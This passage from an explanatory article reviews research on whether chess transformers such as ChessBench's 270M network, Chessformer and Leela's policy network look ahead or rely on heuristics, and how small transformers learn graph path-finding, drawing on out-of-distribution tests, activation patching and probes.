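On balance, the network's behaviour looks more like heuristics than search. It misses four-move tactics, and a smaller version did not improve when trained on evaluations from longer Stockfish searches. The smallest of the three main networks also lost more than 500 rating points when the starting position was unfamiliar. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) examines this weakness in a similar network. These results don't rule out some look-ahead over a few moves, and Jenner and colleagues found evidence of it in one of Leela's networks.

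### Searchless chess since 2024

Other networks have since overtaken the 270M network. Within weeks, Leela's developers compared it with their own networks on puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800, using the same one-move search, and their latest networks solved more. Later in 2024, Monroe and Chalmers introduced Chessformer, a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares and an attention mechanism suited to how pieces move. Their largest version matched the 270M network on puzzles and beat it by about 50 Elo points with one-thirtieth of the computation.

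Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) improved the design further in *Chessformer*, where each layer uses the whole board to compute how strongly each pair of squares should interact. The same attention head can therefore follow many kinds of piece movement in the opening and mainly the king's in the endgame. They anchored their ratings to the 270M network's rating of 2299.

| Network | Search during play | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per choice |
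| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270M | One move deep | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Chessformer (2026), 191M | None | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer (2026), 191M | One move deep | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |

A single forward pass of Chessformer is now somewhat stronger than the 2024 network with its one-move search, and takes less than a fiftieth of the computation. Chessformer also learned from a different planner. Its training games were ones that Leela played against itself, searching 600 positions per move, and it had the same two kinds of target as AlphaZero's network: the search's visit shares and the result of the game. This is still answer-only training. Monroe and colleagues report that the type of network guiding the search that produced the games made almost no difference, and infer that the strength of the search matters much more.

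Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve Chessformer beyond imitation. They reasoned that a good move for a player who will search again next turn may not be the best one for a player who won't, so they let the network play against itself without search and trained it further on the results. The best version gained about 17 ± 8 Elo points, and they warn that this gain is probably inflated because they picked the best of many configurations. This network may have little strength left to gain from a different training signal, or 2,000 training steps may have been too few.

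Their tests also show that the unmodified network solves fewer positions as the required calculation gets longer. A "mate in five" is a position where a player can force checkmate by their fifth turn. The network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five.

Some of this decline is inevitable, because a longer mate offers more chances to go wrong. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that once the network finds the first move of a mate in five, for example, the remaining mate in four is as hard as any other. Dividing each figure by the one before it then gives the success rate on the first move: 99% for mates in two, 94% in three, 83% in four and 75% in five. So the network also gets worse at finding the first move as the mate gets longer. It does not suddenly fail at any particular depth, as it might if it ran a search with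 a fixed number of steps. But even such a search might decline gradually, because the number of lines to examine varies so much between positions.

Puzzle scores can also be a misleading measure of playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8% while its rating fell by about 258 points. Puzzles always have a winning move to find, unlike most positions in a game. The tournament results of Ruoss and colleagues are therefore a better guide to general skill than their high puzzle scores.

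Apart from diffusion models, which run many times for each move, searchless networks remain far behind the same kind of network combined with search. Chessformer's rating of 2466 is about 400 points below that of an older Leela network using 400 rounds of MCTS, on roughly the same scale. When Monroe and colleagues put Chessformer inside the full Leela engine, it added more than 100 points, and the engine went on to beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that, on the paper's own rating scale, a single network scored 1,658 when it played its first choice and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search still added 137 points.

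## Chess positions unlike the training games

The test games in ChessBench came from Lichess, like the training games, and people played them only a month later. Most of the positions are new, but they have familiar features, such as castled kings, ordinary pawn structures and knights on their usual squares. A rule that predicts Stockfish's choice in the training games should predict it about as well in the test games. A network that searches would also do well, so we cannot infer from a high score whether a network searches or uses such a rule.

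Separating the two requires positions that obey the rules of chess but lack its usual regularities. One source is Chess960, which Bobby Fischer proposed in 1996 to stop players relying on memorized openings. It shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, with the bishops on opposite colours, the king between the rooks, and Black's pieces mirroring White's (Barthelemy, 2025, *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*). This gives 960 starting positions, including the standard one. Researchers can also use unusual material, such as three white queens, which is possible only through pawn promotion, or set up positions that no normal game would reach. Stockfish can search from any of these.

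### The network and its tests

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, by Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, uses all of these kinds of position. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on ChessBench's best-move labels, which come from Stockfish 16. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on the same colour of square. These positions made up 0.43% of the data. The network chooses among all 1,968 moves in one forward pass, with no filter for illegal moves. Stockfish 17, searching to a depth of 20, graded the choices.

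Each test set has about 1,000 positions. The strangest set contains two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights.

| Test set | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In its top three | In its top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with unusual material | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
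| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

This network is much weaker than the same-size network Ruoss and colleagues trained. It was trained on about 2.6 billion examples rather than 41 billion, and its Lichess rating in bullet chess (the fastest games) was only 1550. A fully trained network might play unfamiliar positions better.

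### Knowing the rules

The network still chose a legal move on 90% of the boards with knights and rooks, although no training position gave a player more than two knights. Since stored positions cannot explain this, the network probably learned how a knight moves and applies that to each knight on the board. Mészáros and colleagues call this compositional generalization, meaning that the network combines familiar parts in new arrangements.

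Checking whether a move is legal usually requires looking only at the current position, to see what the piece is, where it is going and whether anything is in the way. Pins are harder because a pinned piece shields its own king, and moving it is illegal if the opponent could then capture the king. All four illegal moves on the puzzles with unusual material were moves of pinned pieces. But 342 of those puzzles contained a pinned piece, so the network usually avoided the mistake. It may have done so by checking the opponent's reply or by recognizing a king, a shield and an attacker in a line.

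The network also learns the rules in a consistent order during training. In one puzzle, it first assigned nearly uniform probabilities, then concentrated them on moves of its own side's pieces, and finally on one knight. Across 1,000 ordinary puzzles and 1,000 with unusual material, its preferred move became legal on the ordinary boards first, then on the unusual ones. The total probability it gave to legal moves rose later, again on ordinary boards first. Most of this happened early in training. These measurements cover only legality, so they do not show when the network became good at tactics.

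A model can score well on average and still break the rules in some positions. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and had an opponent choose whichever legal move made an illegal reply most likely. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, compared with 17% when White played the moves the model rated most likely. All 24 models made some illegal moves. Their task was harder than that of a network given the board, though, because they had to work out the position from a list of past moves.

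### Choosing sensible moves

Agreement with Stockfish is a rough measure of quality. Mészáros and colleagues compared Stockfish 17's first choices with the Stockfish 16 labels on 100 ordinary positions and found that they matched on 63%, so the network's 56% on ordinary positions is close to the most one could expect.

The labels may account for part of the drop to about 30% on game positions with extra pieces. An extra queen usually means that one side is winning easily. ChessBench scores every forced mate as 100%, and when several moves tied, Ruoss and colleagues arbitrarily picked one as the best. Training on those labels does little to make a network choose the same winning move as Stockfish 17. The effect is probably even larger on the boards with knights and rooks, because White is so far ahead that many different moves should win.

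However, 30% is not very impressive on these boards. The player had at most two legal moves in 181 of the 1,000 positions with extra pieces, and fewer than ten in 457. Given these counts, choosing legal moves at random would match Stockfish's first choice at least 14% of the time. A better score would measure how much value each move loses, but the published results do not include one.

The Chess960 starting positions are easier to interpret, since neither side is winning. The 89% for the top ten means little, because a starting position has at most 20 legal moves and neither the network nor Stockfish often moves a pawn a single square. The first choices are more informative. The network advanced the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 positions, and Stockfish did so in 267. Always advancing the d-pawn would have matched Stockfish's first choice 15.6% of the time, not far below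 the network's 22.7%. So the network seems to take only limited account of which pieces stand behind the pawns.

### Complete games

Mészáros and colleagues then had the network play 100 games against each of Stockfish's five weakest settings, which add noise to the engine's search. The network scored 61% of the points in standard chess, finishing third of six, but only 36% in Chess960, finishing fifth. Its rating fell from about 105 points above the five engines' average to about 130 below. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in each Chess960 game, so poor opening moves cannot explain the difference.

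Unfamiliarity is a better explanation for the network's decline in Chess960 than difficulty, because Chess960 does not appear to be harder than standard chess. Barthelemy used the gap between Stockfish's two highest-rated moves to estimate how hard it is to find the best moves over the first ten turns, and found that the standard starting position is close to the average of the 960. The rating of Ruoss and colleagues' 9M network against bots on Lichess also fell from 2054 to 1539 in Chess960.

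The 2025 network, however, had nearly the same Lichess rating in both games: 1550 in standard bullet chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also get weaker in Chess960, because they rely on patterns and memorized openings, while Stockfish plays both games the same way. This is plausible, but the network faced very different opponents in the two games. Humans were the opponents in 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games, and the average opponent was rated 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. The network lost 35% of the standard games and 63% of the Chess960 games. With these differences and 100 games of each, the ratings are weak evidence that the network adapts as well as people do.

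They also tried Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network finished last in that tournament, but it won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black against Fairy-Stockfish, an engine built for variants. The network's input doesn't describe the new goal. Capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too, which may be enough to explain the wins as Black. Horde is a poor test for search because a network searching for checkmate as Black could never find one.

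Programs that search can also play worse in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave Leela two seconds of search per position. Its moves lost an average of 3.91 centipawns in well-known openings and 53.73 on boards with randomly placed pieces. Leela's search relies on a network to evaluate positions, and that network had learned from normal games. Random boards also contain more immediate threats, so Pleiss and colleagues warn that the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty are hard to separate.

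### Calculating long forced lines

Puzzles come closer to testing calculation, because every move of the solution is meant to be clearly better than the alternatives. The network of Mészáros and colleagues found the complete solution to 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles with unusual material. The drop is small, but the unusual puzzles differ less from ordinary ones than their material suggests. A third queen on the far side of the board, for example, leaves most tactical patterns unchanged. The unusual puzzles also had slightly shorter solutions, averaging 3.4 moves rather than 3.7.

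ChessBench's puzzles, rated from 399 to 2867, offer another test. Ruoss and colleagues grouped them by rating and compared their 270M network with engines that search. Stockfish did best in every group, followed by Leela, AlphaZero and then the network, which nearly matched AlphaZero. This would be strong evidence that the network had some substitute for deep search if a high rating meant that a puzzle needed one.

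Lichess puzzle ratings measure how hard the puzzles are for people. Lichess takes its puzzles from real games, and *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes how the site treats each attempt to solve one as a rated game between the person and the puzzle. A puzzle's rating rises when people fail. They might fail because the solution is long, or because it starts with a quiet move or a knight retreat that few people consider. A long series of forced checks can be easy, since each check leaves the opponent only one or two replies. *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (2024) also notes that difficulty depends on more than basic game-theory principles.

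A pattern that people rarely see may appear often in the 530 million positions used to train a network. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) notes that nobody has calibrated the puzzle rating scale for language models, although the models in its tests solved fewer of the higher-rated puzzles. The same caution applies to chess networks.

Long solutions also lower the score simply because they give the network more chances to go wrong, as with forced mates. The network chooses one move at a time and sees the new position after each reply, so a four-move puzzle is four separate tests. Looking ahead would usually help most on the first move, but a sacrifice that exposes the king can be a reasonable choice even without calculating what follows. A failed puzzle is also ambiguous, because a network can find the winning move in its middle layers and then output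 a different one.

The distance to a forced mate is a better measure of depth, and Miłosz and colleagues found that Chessformer's accuracy falls steadily as that distance grows.

### Recombining rules and examining continuations

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network has captured more compositional structure than they would expect from statistical pattern matching alone. The legality results justify this conclusion if pattern matching means comparing whole boards with remembered ones. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, which appears to be a later version of the study, drops "compositionality" from its title. It describes the network's reasoning about the rules as robust and makes a weaker claim about strategy.

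Heuristics can also be compositional, as in the arithmetic that Nikankin and colleagues studied. A chess network could similarly have separate rules for knight moves, undefended pieces and exposed kings, and add up their outputs in a new position. This would go well beyond memorization, but the network would not be examining any continuations.

The Chess960 tournament favours this explanation, since the network lost ground to programs that search, even when strong play had already brought the pieces out. But a network with a short internal search and a poor evaluation of unfamiliar positions would also lose ground. Forced mates on strange boards would separate these possibilities better, because a search that reaches checkmate does not need to evaluate the positions before it. A network that searches three turns ahead should find mates within that range about as often with five knights as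 with two, provided the number of lines to examine is similar. The boards with knights and rooks could be used for this test if the grader accepted every move that forces mate in time, instead of only the move Stockfish ranks first.

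## Look-ahead in a network trained on Monte Carlo tree search

Tests on unfamiliar boards cannot show whether a chess network examines continuations. Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence of look-ahead inside the policy network of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), which takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move in one forward pass. Like the ChessBench networks, it was trained to imitate a planner, but its planner is a tree search that itself uses a Leela network.

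### Visit shares as a training target

The usual MCTS rule favours moves that have done well and moves the program has rarely tried. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* gives Leela's version, which also uses the network's probabilities. From each position in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the move has been visited, N_total is the number of visits to the position it is played from, and c is a constant. If N_total is 100, the second term is 4c for an untried move with a probability of 0.4 and 0.2c for one with a probability of 0.02. The first move would need 19 visits before its term fell to 0.2c. The search therefore mostly explores moves that the policy network gives a high probability,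 although if a move turns out well, its Q rises and the search visits it more often.

As in AlphaZero, the training target is each move's share of the visits. If three moves received 600, 150 and 50 of 800 visits, their shares are 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. With π(a) for the shares and p(a) for the network's probabilities, the loss is the cross-entropy

L = −Σ π(a) ln p(a)

A network that gives the three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.85. The lowest possible loss is 0.70, which the network reaches when its probabilities equal the moves' shares of the search's visits. A network that gives 0.98 to the first move and 0.01 to each of the others has a loss of 1.17, even though it picks the right move. Training therefore rewards the network for predicting how the search divided its visits as well as which move it chose.

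A move's share of the search's visits is a poor guide to how good the move is. A move only slightly worse than the best one can get few visits, because the search keeps returning to the best one.

Each improved Leela network guides the search that produces the next targets, whereas a network trained to copy Stockfish gets the same labels however well it plays. The Leela network's weaknesses also affect the targets, because the search uses the network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the program reduces the effect of weak move suggestions by adding random noise to the probabilities at the root during training games.

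The network that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained outside this loop. It learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network, so its own progress did not change its targets. Each target still summarized many of the earlier network's evaluations of later positions, and the new network had to predict it from the current position alone.

### The network and the puzzles

The network has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the residual stream has one vector per square, and each square can attend to all the others. The score of a move depends only on the final vectors at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares they involve, which gave them specific squares to examine.

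The original network takes the current position and the seven before it as input. Jenner and colleagues planned to alter positions by hand, and an altered position has no history, so they fine-tuned the network to use only the current position. The fine-tuned version was as strong as the original.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Counting both players' moves, the rook move is the third. A network that looks ahead should somehow represent the rook on h4 when it chooses the knight move.

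To find puzzles like this, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. They kept those in which Leela's network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, while a much smaller network gave none of them more than 10%. For experiments that needed a forced line, they also required the small network to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

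Keeping only solved puzzles makes sense because a network that fails a puzzle may be looking ahead along some other line, and a researcher would not know which squares to examine. The filter uses only the networks' outputs, so it does not select for any particular internal mechanism. But it restricts the results to tactical positions with a single winning line that the network finds.

The small network is also a weak standard for what heuristics can do. It has about 390,000 parameters, compared with roughly 100 million in the larger one, so a bigger set of heuristics might still solve a puzzle that the small network fails to solve. The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that has just moved there.

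### Patching the third move's square

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred altered positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. From these, they chose one for patching that reduced the larger network's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the smaller network. They patched one square in one layer at a time.

In the knight puzzle, the altered square was h6. Patching had the largest effect at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in a middle layer and at g6 in a late one. The averages over all the puzzles show the same order. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

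For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the altered square and the squares where the first and third moves land. From the other 61, they took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, which makes the comparison demanding. The average drop was 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

The effects at h6 and g6 are easy to explain, since the two positions differ at h6 and the output head reads the knight move partly from g6. The effect at h4 is more interesting because no piece lands there until the third move. The vector at h4 might represent a rook giving checkmate there after the exchange on g6, but it might also represent a feature of the current position, such as that a rook can reach a square near the enemy king. The choice of alterations makes the simplest features of this kind less likely, because the small network would probably have responded to them too.

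The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it landed on a different square from the other moves. This may seem odd, since minimax depends on the opponent's best reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been too obvious to matter in these puzzles. Alternatively, suppressing the best reply might not lower the first move's score, because a good defence counts against the move.

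### One attention entry

If the network stores information about the rook move on h4, and the output head reads the knight move from g6, some part of the network must carry that information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads, one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

An attention head has one attention weight for each ordered pair of squares, so L12H12 has 4,096 (64 × 64). In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest was the one that moves information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", from a later move in the line to an earlier one, though it all happens within a single forward pass.

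They then set this entry to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The entry is one of about 1.5 million attention entries in the whole network.

But the effect was smaller than 1.5 in most of the puzzles, and the comparison depends heavily on sacrifices. In the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the other 4,095 entries did more damage than zeroing the one. Patching the whole head also had a much smaller effect in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may have a different function in them. Their other experiments also gave weaker results in these puzzles, but pointed in the same direction.

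### Piece-movement heads

Carrying information about the rook move to g6 is useful only if the network has worked out that the move is good. Jenner and colleagues looked for this step in what they call piece-movement heads, whose attention follows the legal moves of one kind of piece. In a "knight head", for example, each square attends mainly to the squares a knight's move away. They inspected attention patterns and found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers.

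The existence of these heads is not evidence of look-ahead, because a network needs to represent what each piece attacks in the present position anyway. The input helps with this, since the encoding of each square marks the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. Jenner and colleagues therefore tested whether the heads also process future moves.

In the knight puzzle, a rook on h4 would attack along its row and column. The test blocks the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to d4, where the rook starts. The network can still represent the move from d4 to h4, but the rook heads can't pass on what a rook on h4 would do. Jenner and colleagues took measurements only on puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move, so that there were further consequences to find.

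This reduced the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece or blocking information from a random square had little effect. The effect therefore depends on both the square and the kind of piece, which is hard to explain if the network only marks h4 as an important square.

The network might still use a fairly simple rule, such as one that finds the squares a rook could attack in two moves. That would count as look-ahead, because the rule represents where the rook will be. But the network would not need to represent the rest of the future position, such as which pawn has left its square after the exchange.

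### Reading the third move with a probe

The last experiment asked whether the network's activations identify the third move. Jenner and colleagues built a probe with the same form as an attention score. For each square y, it calculates

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + b

where h_y is the vector at y, h₁ is the vector at the square where the first move lands, and training sets the matrices U and V and the constant b. The probe predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. A second probe then predicts which square the piece will come from.

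Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. The first probe's accuracy peaked after layer 12, at 92%, compared with 15% for the copy with random parameters. Even 15% is higher than the 1.6% expected from guessing among the 64 squares, so the probe can extract a little from the board by itself.

The 92% figure applies to puzzles where the opponent's reply is largely forced and the network finds the winning line. In many ordinary positions, the correct third move depends on the opponent's reply. A random network is also a weak control. A trained network that recognized attacking patterns without following a line might also make the third move easier to decode than a random network does, so probing one would be a harder test.

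The patching and ablation results make the probe evidence more convincing, because they show that information stored at the third move's square affects the network's choice.

### One line in selected positions

Jenner and colleagues make a good case that the network looks ahead in many of these puzzles. They do not claim it does so in every position, and they did not measure how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. Most positions in a game have no forced win, and heuristics might be enough to choose a move in them.

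They also followed only the correct line, without testing whether the network compares it with others, and did not explain how the network arrives at the rook move as a continuation. The network could be mixing heuristics with look-ahead, recognizing the combination from a familiar arrangement of pieces and then checking whether the follow-up works.

The result makes look-ahead more plausible in the 270M ChessBench network, which is similar to Leela's in architecture and strength. Jenner and colleagues raised this possibility but did not examine that network. Its training differed enough that it might have learned something else.

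### Longer lines and other kinds of position

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fine-tuned network and extended them to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, because this made a large difference. In the table, the three letters stand for the squares where the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move land, in order.

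| Destinations | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece the opponent just moved | Weak |

The same order holds for the third and fifth moves, but only partly for the seventh. In most kinds of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's square noticeably reduced the odds of the correct first move. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most of the puzzle types Cruz tested, and a probe could predict that move only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one. Cruz's summary that the network processes information "up to seven moves ahead" is therefore generous. The evidence is reasonably good for five moves, counting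 the one the network is about to play.

The probes could also decode the opponent's replies, which are the second and fourth moves in the sequence, although patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. So the network has information about the replies, but it may use it less directly than information about the player's own moves.

L12H12 is also involved at these longer distances. When the fifth move follows a capture on the third move's square, the head carries information from the fifth move's square to the first move's and, in some puzzles, to the third move's. It therefore responds to similar sequences of squares at different points in the line. Cruz takes this as a sign of general mechanisms rather than rules tied to a particular turn. A search program also reuses the same step at every depth, but it applies that step repeatedly, whereas L12H12 acts only once.

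Other results look less like a uniform search routine. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more in lines that don't. In three-move puzzles of the A, B, C and A, C, C types, no single head had a strong effect when patched. A few types of longer puzzle also did not fit the pattern that Cruz proposed for L12H12. A hand-written search would use the same procedure in all of these positions and would treat checkmate as one more result to compare.

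### Two lines in the same position

Cruz also tested whether the network represents more than one line. The test used positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and then, in each line, gave at least 70% to one reply and to one follow-up. The important squares also had to be distinct, and neither line could end in checkmate. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

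Suppose the two lines begin with moves A1 and B1 and continue, after the opponent's replies, with A3 and B3. Patching the square where B3 lands often made the network more likely to play A1, and patching the square where A3 lands often made it more likely to play B1. The network seems to use information about how both lines continue. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and the published results for each arrangement of squares come from only 36 to 111 puzzles.

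Because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, lowering B1's probability will usually raise A1's, even if the network never compares the two lines. The result is still informative because it shows that B1's score depends on B3. In these puzzles, L12H12 also carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but little between the lines. Lin and colleagues similarly report in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* that a later Leela network processes candidate moves largely in parallel.

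This is closer to search than look-ahead along a single line is. The network appears to represent at least two continuations, each affecting the score of its own first move, and the output head turns the scores into a ranking. But the output head would rank scores from simple heuristics in the same way, so the ranking alone is weak evidence of search. Cruz also chose positions with one likely reply to each first move, so the experiment could not show whether the network evaluates several replies to the same move, as minimax must. Cruz acknowledges that the results do not settle whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

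The Lichess puzzles contained no suitable examples in which the network's top two moves both led to mate on the player's next turn, so Cruz made some by hand. In one simple position, the network chose neither mating line, but head L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of both, though weakly. When Cruz altered the position to discourage the rook moves, the network ranked the mating lines highest, and the head attended to their squares much more strongly.

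## Path-finding learned from answers alone

Researchers have found parts of a look-ahead mechanism in chess networks, but nobody can describe the whole computation from position to move. Path-finding in small graphs is simple enough that a full description is nearly possible. A graph is a set of vertices connected by edges. The network receives a list of edges, a start and a goal, and learns to output either a path between them or its first step. The training is answer-only, and an ordinary program supplies the answers.

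Programmers normally use breadth-first or depth-first search to find a path. Both handle one vertex at a time, so a large graph may need hundreds of sequential steps, far more than the number of layers in a small transformer. The transformers that learn the task use other algorithms.

### Climbing from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on binary trees with 16 vertices. The input listed the edges in random order, then gave a leaf (a vertex with nothing below it) as the goal and the root as the start. The network wrote the path one vertex at a time, and got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. A tree has only one path between any two vertices, so any search algorithm would have produced the same training answers.

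The network traces the path backward from the goal. Only one edge leads down to each vertex, so it has only one route to follow, whereas a program that starts from the root may have to explore both branches at every junction. Suppose the path is 1 → 4 → 7 → 9. The first layer adds each vertex's parent to that vertex's position, so the position for 9 also holds 7. It also copies the goal, 9, to the last token position, where the network makes its prediction. The second layer finds the edge that ends in 9 and adds 7 to the last position. The third layer adds 4 and the fourth adds 1. Since 1 is the current vertex, the next step must be 4.

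Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. It is look-ahead but not search, because the network never compares alternatives.

To test this account, the researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a different tree. If the head in the third layer writes only the vertex two edges above the goal, swapping its outputs between any two trees with the same vertex there should make no difference. Performance stayed close to normal for paths of up to five edges, the farthest that six layers can climb when the first is used for copying.

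For longer paths, the network also climbs from other vertices at the same time. It stores these partial paths at token positions that no longer hold anything useful, such as commas, and later joins them to the path from the goal. When Brinkmann and colleagues overwrote these positions with activations from other trees, predictions hardly changed for goals up to five edges away but got much worse for goals farther away.

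The last two layers add a heuristic favouring vertices directly below the current one that have branches of their own. If the goal is more than one step away, a vertex with nothing below it must be wrong, so the heuristic can eliminate options without tracing the path. It often leaves only one option on long paths, because trees with long paths branch less. The network therefore combines an exact algorithm of limited reach with a heuristic for cases beyond that reach.

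### Merging sets of reachable vertices

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues found that their trained networks used a faster method than climbing one edge per layer. The graphs had one-way edges and no loops, and the network had to output only the next vertex on a path to the goal.

In this method, which they call path-merging, each vertex stores the set of vertices it can reach. At each layer, it adds the set of a vertex that it can already reach. Take a chain of eight edges, with vertices numbered from 0 to 8:

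| Merges | Farthest vertex that 0 can reach | Where this comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | The edge from 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 | The set of vertex 1, which reaches 2 |
| 2 | 4 | The set of vertex 2, which by now reaches 4 |
| 3 | 8 | The set of vertex 4, which by now reaches 8 |

The third merge works because vertex 4's set has been growing at the same time. Breadth-first search and backward chaining would each need eight sequential steps here. Path-merging needs three, but does more work in total because it computes a set for every vertex, including those on branches that don't lead to the goal.

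This is closer to search than backward chaining is. The network computes where many branches lead, so it can pick the one that contains the goal. But it never tries a branch and then backtracks, and it doesn't score each continuation.

To identify the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and recorded which ones affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see what information each of these weights depended on. This gave them a diagram of the computation for each input. They searched each diagram for an unbroken series of merges connecting every vertex on the path to the output, and found one in almost all examples for their successful networks, but not in an untrained network.

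The networks did not always merge the largest sets available. They had more layers than the training graphs required, so they could solve those graphs without doubling their reach at every layer. This probably explains why a network trained on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

### Navigating by distance

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to write shortest paths in graphs of up to ten vertices. It was 99.42% accurate on new graphs. Two layers are too few to follow a long path one edge at a time, and the researchers found no sign of backward chaining.

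Instead, the network seems to give each edge coordinates that resemble those computed from the graph's line graph. The line graph has a vertex for every edge of the original graph, and it connects two vertices if their edges share an endpoint. The eigenvectors of a matrix describing these connections provide the coordinates, which tend to be similar for edges that are close together in the original graph.

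For example, a chain a–b–c–d has the edges ab, bc and cd, whose first coordinates are 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Someone travelling from b to d can start with ab or bc, and only cd reaches d. On the map, bc is 0.71 away from cd and ab is 1.41 away, so the traveller should take bc.

Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that works this way. At each vertex, it finds the available edge whose coordinates are closest to those of an edge at the goal, and moves along it. It keeps no frontier and never backtracks, but the coordinates depend on the whole graph, so the distance estimate already contains information about what lies between the current vertex and the goal. The program found a shortest path in 99.32% of the test cases.

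Three results are evidence that the network does something similar. After the first layer, distances between the network's edge representations correlate at 0.92 with distances on the mathematical map. In the second layer, one attention head attends to edges at the current vertex and another to edges at the goal. Cohen and colleagues also predicted that the network's vectors would need more entries than the graph has edges. A graph with ten vertices can have up to 45 edges, and a network with 32 entries per vector failed while one with 64 succeeded. The smaller network learned when they limited the graphs to 25 edges.

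This is weaker evidence than the replacement tests on trees. Any representation that puts neighbouring edges close together would correlate with the map, and most ways of storing a graph need more room for more edges. The similar accuracies are weak evidence too, because two different methods that rarely fail will both score about 99%. The program also had some flexibility, because it used one coordinate for about 80% of graphs and more for the rest. A better test would be to move an edge on the network's internal map and check whether the route changes as predicted.

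### Training data that rewards a shortcut

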